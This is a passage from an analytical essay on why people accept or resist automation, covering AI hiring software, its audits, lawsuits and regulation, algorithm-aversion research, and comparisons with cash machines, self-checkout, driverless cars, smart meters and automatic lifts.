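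Once someone applies, the employer's system reads the résumé and compares it with the job description. Many application forms also contain knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, and a wrong answer ends the application. Workday, a large supplier, says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday has separate features that compare a résumé with the job posting, measure how well an application fits the job, and find past applicants who might suit a new opening.

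Applicants who get through may then take a test, such as a personality questionnaire or a game that measures attention. The interview comes next. In a recorded interview, applicants answer questions on camera without a live interviewer, and software may score the answers. In an AI-led interview, they talk to a program that can ask follow-up questions.

When an employer sets a cut-off score and the system rejects everyone below it, the score alone decides who is rejected. Ranking applicants can have nearly the same effect. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 résumés. The recruiter chooses whom to meet, but the ranking has already ruled out the other 950, and nobody will notice if some of them were ranked too low.

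Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90 percent of those with a recruitment system used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88 percent agreed that qualified people are screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly.

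### Why applicants rarely objected

Around 2012, Kyle Behm, an American student, applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket and didn't get an interview. A friend who worked there told him a personality test had flagged him. Behm recognised some of the questions from an assessment he had taken during treatment for bipolar disorder. His father, a lawyer, began legal action against several employers that used such tests.

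After a tutoring company called iTutorGroup rejected another applicant, she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. US regulators said the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

Most applicants have no friend inside the company and no reason to apply twice. They don't know how the software treated anyone else, so they can't tell a biased system from bad luck. This is probably the main reason ranking software spread with so little protest. Approval is a poor explanation, because about two-thirds of Americans in a 2023 survey cited by Wang and colleagues would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

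Secrecy may be only part of the reason hiring software met little opposition in its early years. The early systems mostly searched for words a recruiter had chosen, which gave applicants less to object to than a program that learns its own criteria. Public distrust of technology companies was also growing by the time opposition appeared.

### Amazon's résumé tool and HireVue's face analysis

In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built and abandoned a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on résumés received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, its developers had noticed that it marked women down for technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected how the tool handled those terms but couldn't be sure that it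 wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The tool may therefore have kept few people, or none, from getting a job. Amazon had already abandoned it by the time the public heard about it, but it still became the standard example of biased hiring software.

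HireVue, which sells software for recorded job interviews, affected far more people. In 2019 The Washington Post reported that more than 100 employers had used its system on more than a million applicants. Facial movements could account for 29 percent of an applicant's score. That November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The group argued that the scores were unproven and that HireVue had misled people by denying that it used facial recognition.

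HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it added little to what the software got from applicants' words. The FTC had taken no public action. HireVue continued to score interviews, but without the feature that critics found easiest to attack.

The systems people objected to all had a detail that anyone could understand and resent. The amount of harm doesn't explain the objections, since Amazon's system probably did very little harm. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes another such detail, from a journalist who later tested an AI interview app. She answered its questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English.

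### When people prefer a machine's judgement

These reactions might come from algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reported five experiments with more than 2,000 participants in total.

In three of the experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. In the others, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice the model's error on the airline task. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were much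 less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. This was true even of people who had seen the model beat a human.

Giving people a little control can reverse this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers asked people to predict pupils' scores on a maths test. In the first experiment, with nearly 300 participants, about a third chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters if they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a later experiment, people were almost as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two points as when they could adjust them by ten, so people seem to want some control but not necessarily much.

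Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45 percent of the way towards advice from the algorithm and 30 percent of the way towards advice from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

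These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and many of Dietvorst's participants were also willing to bet on the model before they saw it err. People may trust a machine at first and then forgive its errors less readily than a person's.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the task. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. People relied less on algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as giving financial advice. Presenting a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Hiring could seem objective to an employer, who may see it as predicting performance from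 data, but subjective to an applicant, who may see it as a judgement of character.

In all these experiments, people were asked whether they would use a machine's judgement for their own purposes. Job applicants don't have that choice, and a recruiter who appreciates an algorithm may use it to rank applicants who are averse to it.

### What applicants consider fair

David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and one experiment in a large organisation with 1,654. People thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same decision. They assumed the algorithm had reduced them to numbers and left out their circumstances. An applicant who took two years off to care for a parent, for example, may hope a recruiter will ask about the gap.

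This objection doesn't depend on bias. An employer could prove that its software treats men and women equally and still leave applicants feeling that nobody had considered them as individuals.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the value of a fair procedure from the value of an accurate one. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what recourse applicants had.

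| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
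| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued having a human in charge about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Human review didn't matter more to them in systems that made more mistakes, which suggests they valued it for more than the chance to correct a mistake. The value they placed on the audit and on the option to see a human also stayed about the same however many mistakes the system made.

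Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants partly value procedures as a sign of respect. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that applicants doubt an appeal would work in a system that makes so many errors. The choices were also hypothetical, and applicants gave up nothing to get the safeguards, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

The small gap between the first two rows is more worrying. Job seekers liked having AI screen applicants before a human decides almost as much as having a human decide on everyone, yet no human sees the applicants the AI rejects. An employer could therefore win much of the goodwill of a human decision while giving rejected applicants little protection. Human review after a rejection would protect them more, and it also seems to improve how they feel. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software,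 describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation.

People may think an algorithm's decisions are less fair than a person's and still be less angry when it discriminates. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies of how people react to gender discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm could have a prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable.

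This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the software absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on people. A company might therefore reasonably prefer a biased program to a biased recruiter, even though one program can reject far more applicants. Connecticut has tried to remove this advantage. Since 1 October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

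### An AI interviewer for 70,000 applicants

The best evidence that applicants will accept a machine interviewer comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with a recruitment firm in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March and June 2025, and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna used the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

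Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78 percent chose the AI. Among those assigned an interviewer, 9.7 percent of the AI group received a job offer, compared with 8.7 percent of the human group. The AI group was also 17 percent more likely to start a job and still be in it a month later. Only 15 percent of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to lead to more offers. People hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews, according to a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026).

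Applicants found the AI less natural but rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall. Among those who answered the survey, 3.3 percent of the AI group felt the interviewer had discriminated against them by gender, compared with 6 percent of the human group. Only 14 percent of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, so these answers are weaker evidence than the job offers, which the firm recorded for everyone.

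Several features of the experiment probably made the AI more popular with applicants. It could interview them at any hour, including right after they were invited, and Jabarian and Henkel think this convenience may be a primary reason for its popularity. Cash machines first attracted customers in much the same way. The applicants were also mostly in their twenties, and only 19 percent of those surveyed expected AI to affect them badly at work.

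The way the firm offered the choice may also have mattered. Applicants who didn't reply in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Continuing with the AI is easier than waiting for someone else. Of the people who made the choice at an office, 69 percent picked the AI, compared with 82 percent of those who applied remotely. Since 69 percent is still a large majority, the way the choice was offered can't explain the whole result.

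Applicants who accepted an AI interviewer didn't always prefer one. About 22 percent of applicants given a choice picked a human, but only 5 percent of those in AI interviews ended them because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so roughly three-quarters of those who would have preferred a human apparently accepted the AI when they had no choice. The fraction could be smaller, because some people may have hung up without saying why. But an employer that looked only at refusals would badly underestimate how many applicants wanted a human interviewer.

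The experiment's most important limit is that human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew it. It shows that many people will talk to a machine when a person evaluates what they say, but not that they would accept the machine's verdict. Job seekers' choices in Wang's experiment suggest that they would mind being judged by a machine much more than being interviewed by one. A useful follow-up would keep the AI interviewer for everyone and vary whether a person or the AI makes the hiring decision.

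Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. Registering the experiment in advance reduces the concern about bias, but a replication at an unconnected firm would still be valuable.

### How to test software for discrimination

A common test for discrimination in hiring tools starts with the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests a practice may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look.

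Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a résumé-ranking tool passes 120 of the men and 42 of the women to a recruiter.

- Men's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 30 percent
- Women's selection rate: 42 ÷ 200 = 21 percent
- Impact ratio: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

The tool fails the test. It would have needed to pass six more women, or 48 in total, to reach 0.80. A failure doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the criteria are necessary for the job. With small numbers, the result can depend on one person. If the tool passed 12 of 40 men, it would fall below the threshold if it passed 4 of 20 women (a ratio of 0.67) and meet it if it passed 5 (0.83).

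A tool can also pass an audit when it shouldn't. Suppose it did pass 48 women, but rejected another 50 who had left the gender question blank. The true rate for women would be 48 out of 250, or 19.2 percent, and the ratio would be 0.64. An auditor who excluded applicants of unknown gender would still report 0.80.

Testing each hiring tool separately can hide a larger disparity across the whole process. Suppose an advert filter, a résumé ranker and an interview score each let women through at 0.85 times the rate for men. Each tool passes when tested alone, but a woman has to get through all three, so her overall chance relative to a man's is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

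### New York's missing audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require such audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a terrible result and keep using the tool.

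Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as job seekers would and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets one of these conditions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software.

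Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. Lawyers could use the audit in a discrimination case, which might cost much more than the city's fine.

The city did little to find out who was hiding results. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Applicants often didn't know that AI tools had screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

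Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the responsible city agency has a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises them to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest lawsuit over hiring software is against a supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success.

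Workday argues that employers made the decisions. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let it do some of the screening of applicants. If that theory succeeds, a supplier could be liable for discrimination along with its customers. In 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

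In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Mobley's lawyers also want to represent everyone affected by alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants". On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject that request and break up the age claim. Mills reports that breaking up the claim would turn the group action into individual lawsuits, and that a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

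Workday has a reasonable point that the applicants' experiences differ. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues two companies built the three disputed features, the features learned from different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the case. But applicants can hardly supply this evidence, because only Workday and the employers have the records. British bank customers had the same difficulty when they disputed withdrawals, and their banks also wanted to split a group action into separate claims.

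No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The case has established only that a supplier may have to answer the question.

### Laws in Illinois, Colorado and Europe

Illinois acted early on recorded interviews, and since 2020 has required employers to tell applicants if AI will analyse a video interview, explain how it works and get their consent. A broader law, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect.

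Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect. The state repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as new California rules on automated decisions, notes Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

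The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked for Colorado's detailed rules to be delayed by at least another year, in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The letter lists meaningful human review among the obligations that would affect businesses most. Job seekers in Wang's experiment valued human review more than twice as much as the audit that New York requires, so the safeguard applicants want more may also be the one employers find harder to provide.

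The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. This rules out some kinds of facial analysis in interviews. The Act also classes software that filters or evaluates applicants as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

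The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, already gave European applicants some protection. It gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Where the law allows such a decision, they can often ask for a person to step in and can contest the result. Employers may avoid these rules by having a recruiter approve the software's list, because the decision is then not made solely by a machine.

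### How disclosure can create opposition

Suppose an employer has used ranking software for ten years without a complaint, and a new law requires it to tell applicants about the software. Complaints may then rise, even if the software hasn't changed or has become fairer, because rejected applicants now know about it and can suspect it. If the employer also publishes an audit, a journalist or lawyer can compare results across groups, which no single applicant could do.

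Disclosure can also help rejected applicants act together. They normally can't form the kind of group resistance that Nordhoff describes, because they don't know who the others are. In the Workday case, a judge's 2025 decision allowed lawyers to notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 people joined the claim.

This gives employers a reason to stay quiet. An honest employer that posts an audit may attract complaints and lawsuits that a rival avoids by deciding the law doesn't cover it. Some New York employers avoided the problem by giving up the tools before the city enforced the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A rule that made it harder for employers to exempt themselves would put honest ones at less of a disadvantage, because applicants would see how common the software is and could compare employers.

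Disclosure doesn't always put applicants off. Anna told every applicant that it was an AI, and only about one in twenty refused to continue. But the applicants also learned that a person would make the decision. In New York, employers must explain in the notice how to ask for an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one. An applicant who dislikes the software may have no option but to withdraw, and someone who needs the job probably won't. Telling people that a machine will judge them, without giving them any way to challenge it, seems especially likely to cause resentment.

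The evidence for this is still indirect. Journalists and courts prompted the clearest cases of opposition, and New York's law has revealed too little to test the idea. *Null Compliance* found only 13 notices, so it is unsurprising that its researchers knew of no complaints to the city when they published. Illinois's new law could provide a better test if employers obey it, because far more applicants would learn that software had scored them.

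Keeping hiring software secret can keep complaints low for a long time, but applicants can't get used to software they don't know about. An employer that has heard no complaints about a hidden ranking tool has learned almost nothing about whether applicants would accept it.

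## How well the predictors fit the five cases

No single condition clearly separates the machines people stopped arguing about from those they still dispute. Cars have two rows in the table below because people received driver assistance and driverless cars so differently. Visibility means how easily the people affected can tell that a machine is at work. This condition does not come from earlier research, but it is included because applicants rarely objected to hiring software they didn't know about.

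| Automation | Benefit to the user | Human alternative | Liability | Organised losers | Bystander risk | Judgement of persons | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | Cash at any hour | Yes, in banking hours | Bank in the US; often the customer in Britain until the 1990s | No | Very low | No | High | Normalized |
| Self-checkout | Time saved on small shops | Often only after a long queue | Store loses the stock, but may suspect the shopper | Cashiers' union | Very low | Partly | High | Routine but disputed, with new laws |
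| Robot vacuum | Less vacuuming | Yes | Mostly the owner | No | Privacy only | No | High for the robot, low for its data | Normalized |
| Driver assistance | Safer or easier driving | Yes, the driver stays in charge | Mostly the driver | No | Serious | No | Fairly low | Mostly normalized |
| Driverless car | A ride | For passengers, not for pedestrians | Usually the company, if its car is at fault | Drivers' unions | Serious | No | High | Backlash |
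| Hiring software | Time saved for the employer | Rarely | Unsettled | No | None | Yes | Low | Quiet for about 25 years, then backlash |

Several entries are debatable. Self-checkout only partly judges people, because the machine detects a mismatch but an employee decides what it means. Cash machines have no organised losers because most tellers kept their jobs while banks installed them. Hiring software has no organised losers either, because rejected applicants seldom know one another. Both kinds of car count as a serious risk to bystanders because the entry describes how badly a crash can hurt someone, not how often crashes happen. Liability for driver assistance falls "mostly" on the driver because a Florida jury gave Tesla a third of the blame for Naibel Benavides Leon's death.

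The human alternative is the hardest column to fill in, because the entry can depend on whether we take the user's or the bystander's point of view. The column fits perfectly only if we switch from one to the other between rows. All three normalized machines have a good alternative, and the three contested ones seem to have a poor one or none. But driverless cars fit this pattern only for pedestrians, who can't choose a human driver for the car coming towards them, since a passenger can order an ordinary taxi. If pedestrians are the people who count, the entry for driver assistance has to change too, because nobody asked Benavides whether she accepted Autopilot.

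### What six rows can't show

With seven conditions and only six rows, a good fit could easily be luck. If each condition were marked present or absent by coin toss, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the seven would match is about 10 percent. Allowing rules that join two conditions with "and" or "or" would add 42 more rules to try. Repeating the whole exercise ten times would then produce about four perfect fits on average. The real entries aren't random, but whoever fills them in already knows the outcomes, which makes a good fit even easier to find.

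The choice of cases has a similar weakness. These automations are well known partly because their outcomes are so clear, and a random sample of everyday machines would include many, such as automatic doors, that hardly anyone discusses. The date of the assessment also matters, because in 2015 hiring software looked uncontroversial and no American state had a staffing law for self-checkout.

Outcomes also differ between places. Robotaxis carry passengers in Phoenix but not in New York City, and a predictor that has the same value for robotaxis in both cities can't explain the difference.

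Comparing people's responses to the same machine when only the terms of using it change, as at Citibank in 1983, is more informative than comparing their responses to different machines.

### Smart meters under different rules

Smart meters are a useful outside check because governments have introduced much the same device on different terms. A smart meter records a home's electricity or gas use at short intervals and sends the readings to the company that runs the network. Readings every 15 minutes can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they are using.

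In 2008, the Dutch government proposed to put a smart meter in every home. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes two bills under which anyone who refused could face a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. After the data protection authority objected, the minister agreed that energy suppliers would need a customer's consent to see the detailed readings. The meter and a daily reading stayed compulsory, and the lower house passed the bills.

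The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned Cuijpers and Koops to test the plan against the European Convention on Human Rights, and they concluded that it violated the right to privacy. In April 2009, the Senate refused to accept the bills without changes. The compulsion and the threat of prison alarmed senators most.

Dutch bills in 2010 let people refuse a smart meter without penalty, or keep one and ask the network company to stop reading it. Companies installed about 600,000 meters in a trial phase that began in 2012, according to the International Energy Agency's *Smart metering*. The consumer regulator, ACM, reported that more than 98 percent of consumers accepted the meters.

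Very few people refused a meter once they had the right to, which is decent evidence that compulsion had been the main problem. It isn't proof, because the government changed several terms at once and some people in the trial had asked for a meter. Senators and a consumers' association, rather than mass protest by householders, had stopped the compulsory version, and nobody had measured how many households would have refused it.

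*Smart meters and public acceptance* (Hess, 2014) compares British Columbia with seven US states. The province's electricity company at first let no one refuse a smart meter, and householders were angry. Some locked their old meters to keep installers out, and the company caused widespread outrage by writing to say that it would break through the locks. In January 2013, with about 95 percent of the meters in place, it agreed not to install the rest without the homeowner's permission.

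Hess concluded that opposition was stronger where customers couldn't opt out. But he chose the seven states because they had adopted opt-out rules, so the comparison leaves out places where companies imposed the meters and few people complained.

Most customers who could opt out didn't. About 4 percent opted out in Vermont, where it was free, and 1 percent in Maine, where it cost $40 plus $12 a month, or $184 in the first year. In one part of British Columbia, though, 18 percent opted out. Opponents in Maine later campaigned against the fee, much as First Chicago's critics had attacked its charge for seeing a teller.

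An opt-out is less useful to people who fear the radio waves from wireless meters, the most common complaint in the press reports Hess studied, because they can refuse a meter but still live next door to one. Similarly, passengers can avoid driverless cars by taking another taxi, but pedestrians still have to cross the road in front of them.

Britain's smart meter programme shows that a right to refuse doesn't guarantee success, although the problem there was delay rather than backlash. *Navigating implementation dilemmas in technology-forcing policies* (Geels, Sareen and colleagues, 2021) reports that smart meters spread rapidly in the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal but slowed down in Britain, where customers could also opt out. *Vulnerability and resistance in the UK's smart meter* (Sovacool, 2017) reports that British suppliers had installed only 7 percent of the target number by late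 2016.

### Which comparisons deserve the most weight

The available comparisons within one technology vary a good deal in quality. Ranked by how much they reveal about backlash, they are roughly:

1. Citibank's 1983 rule on who could see a teller. Only the rule changed, the bank soon reversed it, and customers objected in public.
2. The railway self-service experiment and the AI interviews in the Philippines. The researchers controlled the terms, which makes these the best evidence of cause, but they measured individual reactions and not protest.
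3. First Chicago's teller fee. The tellers and machines stayed, but the bank replaced its old accounts at the same time.
4. The Dutch smart meter. The government clearly reversed its policy, but it changed several terms over several years.
5. American and British liability rules for cash machines. The machines were similar, but the countries differed in other ways.
6. Driver assistance and driverless cars. The pedestrians are the same, but removing the driver also changes who runs the car and whose job is at stake.

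People's freedom to refuse a machine or choose a person is the best-supported predictor, because the top four all concern it. Bystander risk has much less support. A good test would keep a car's software the same and change only whether a person sits behind the wheel. Waymo came close when it began to remove its safety drivers, but people in Chandler had already attacked its cars while the drivers were still there, so the empty seat can't fully explain the attacks.

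Experiments with written scenarios could fill some of these gaps, because researchers can vary one condition at a time. *Using Experimental Vignettes to Study Early-Stage Automation Adoption* (Janböcke, Löffler and Hassenzahl, 2020) reports three online studies, each with 60 to 120 participants, about working with future AI systems. In the first, people expected to be less satisfied as more of the work became automatic. The researchers acknowledge that participants only read about the machine. Experiencing it can matter a lot. Drivers, for example, tolerated audible speeding warnings far less than they had predicted.

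### Whether opposition fades with familiarity

One rival explanation is that people object to anything new until they get used to it. Psychologists have good evidence for part of this. In 1968, Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of faces, some as many as 25 times. People tended to give more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Robert Bornstein reviewed more than 200 such experiments in 1989 and found a modest average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking.

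People have little reason to dislike a nonsense word, though. Philip Brickman and colleagues found in 1972 that repetition could make people like something even less if they disliked it at the start. A shopper whose self-checkout calls an attendant every week is repeating an unpleasant experience. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) similarly argues that direct experience of a danger can reassure people, as with driving, or alarm them, as with floods.

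Familiarity seems to explain why people came to accept automatic lifts. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, reports that the industry had a lift without an operator by 1900, but the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. People would step in, see nobody at the controls and walk out.

In September 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike. *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reported on the fifth day that thousands of workers were idle, and Henn says 1.5 million people couldn't get to their offices. Building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers advertised lifts with pictures of children and grandmothers, and fitted them with a soothing recorded voice, a red stop button and an emergency telephone. The operators' union leader said in a news report on Realtime1960s (1963) that New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and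 10,000 by 1963.

Familiarity probably explains little of this. Few passengers had the chance to get used to automatic lifts before the strike, because operators still ran most lifts. Afterwards, passengers got a way to stop the car and a person to call, which should have helped if control and human help matter. The earliest push-button lifts also answered only one call at a time, so they would have been impractical in a busy office tower even if passengers had been comfortable using them.

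The lifts also count against one of the predictors, because the operators had a union that could paralyse the city and it still couldn't save their jobs. The strike gave owners a strong reason to replace them. Some passengers did miss the operators, who had also been a kind of guard, and a stop button couldn't replace that. In 1963, some young women refused to board an empty lift and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside.

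Self-checkout is stronger evidence against familiarity as a predictor of acceptance. Long use didn't end the dispute over the machines, since American cities and states began to pass staffing laws about three decades after they spread. A union drove most of those laws, so they don't prove that ordinary shoppers stayed annoyed all that time, and The Grocer's survey suggests that many British shoppers now prefer the machines.

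Other technologies, including AI in general, have become less popular as they became more common. The share of Americans who thought driverless cars were the safest option fell as the cars spread, and Hess found that newspapers reported health fears about smart meters more often after installation. Familiarity seems to help most when people chose the machine and it serves them well. If so, familiarity may strengthen acceptance that something else caused.

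### Fear of loss and fear of novelty

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, argued that new machines usually don't cause trouble if they take nothing away from anyone, which suggests that people don't mainly fear novelty. His book *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) examines 600 years of opposition to new technology. In an interview published by The Conversation, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people resist losing income, identity, worldview or power, and resist harder if they expect a small group to benefit while many others bear the risk.

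One of Juma's examples is margarine. According to Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016), the American dairy industry persuaded five states to require makers of imitation butter to dye it pink. The dairies were worried that people might buy margarine instead of butter, not that it was unfamiliar.

Everyday automation mostly fits this argument. Robot vacuums were strange at first, but most buyers lost nothing by using them. Citibank's customers had been using its ATMs for about six years when the bank took away their tellers. Both cases are hard to explain if novelty is the main reason people resist automation.

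Juma went too far in claiming that perceptions drive resistance and "actual evidence" does not. The Swing rioters were right that threshing machines were taking their winter wages. His argument is also hard to disprove, because "identity, worldview or power" covers so much that someone looking back at a dispute can nearly always find a loss. Loss alone also isn't enough to cause resistance, since no campaign formed to save American bank tellers' jobs.

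Juma thought resistance typically came from established industries and social orders that worried about displacement, according to TWAS, an international science academy. Mechanical refrigeration, for example, alarmed ice sellers. New York's taxi lobby fits this description well, but resistance to self-checkout doesn't, because established supermarkets installed the machines themselves.

### When one event becomes a symbol

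Publicity is another possible explanation, since a single shocking event can determine what people think of a technology they have never used. Kasperson and colleagues called the general process the social amplification of risk. They wanted to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor, and hardly reacts to serious ones such as radon gas in homes.

In their account, information about a risk passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, each of whom selects and reshapes it. Heavy coverage, drama, powerful symbols and open disagreement among experts tend to increase concern. People then act on what they have heard, and the effects, such as lost sales or new rules, can spread to companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers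 celebrated until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter.

The framework includes Slovic's idea that some events signal a wider danger, as the Cruise crash did for driverless cars and Amazon's abandoned résumé tool did for hiring software. But the damage from the Cruise crash spread less than in the cheese case. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and later expanded its fleet to thousands of cars.

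Publicity often has little effect. The leaked Roomba photographs, for example, led to no sizeable boycott. Concern can also fade with the coverage. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes a study in which people saw more risk in genetically modified food as media attention grew, and less as it declined. However, the publicity also lowered their opinion of the food's benefits for at least a year.

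Critics have objected to the idea of amplification from the beginning. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* describes a problem that the sociologist Arie Rip raised in 1988. Anyone who claims that the public is reacting too strongly to a risk needs to know how strong a reaction would be right, and Kasperson and colleagues gave no way to measure that. They denied that there was any "true" risk for society to distort, but they started from cases in which the public disagreed with experts. Without a standard, calling a risk "amplified" can become a polite way to dismiss people who worry about it.

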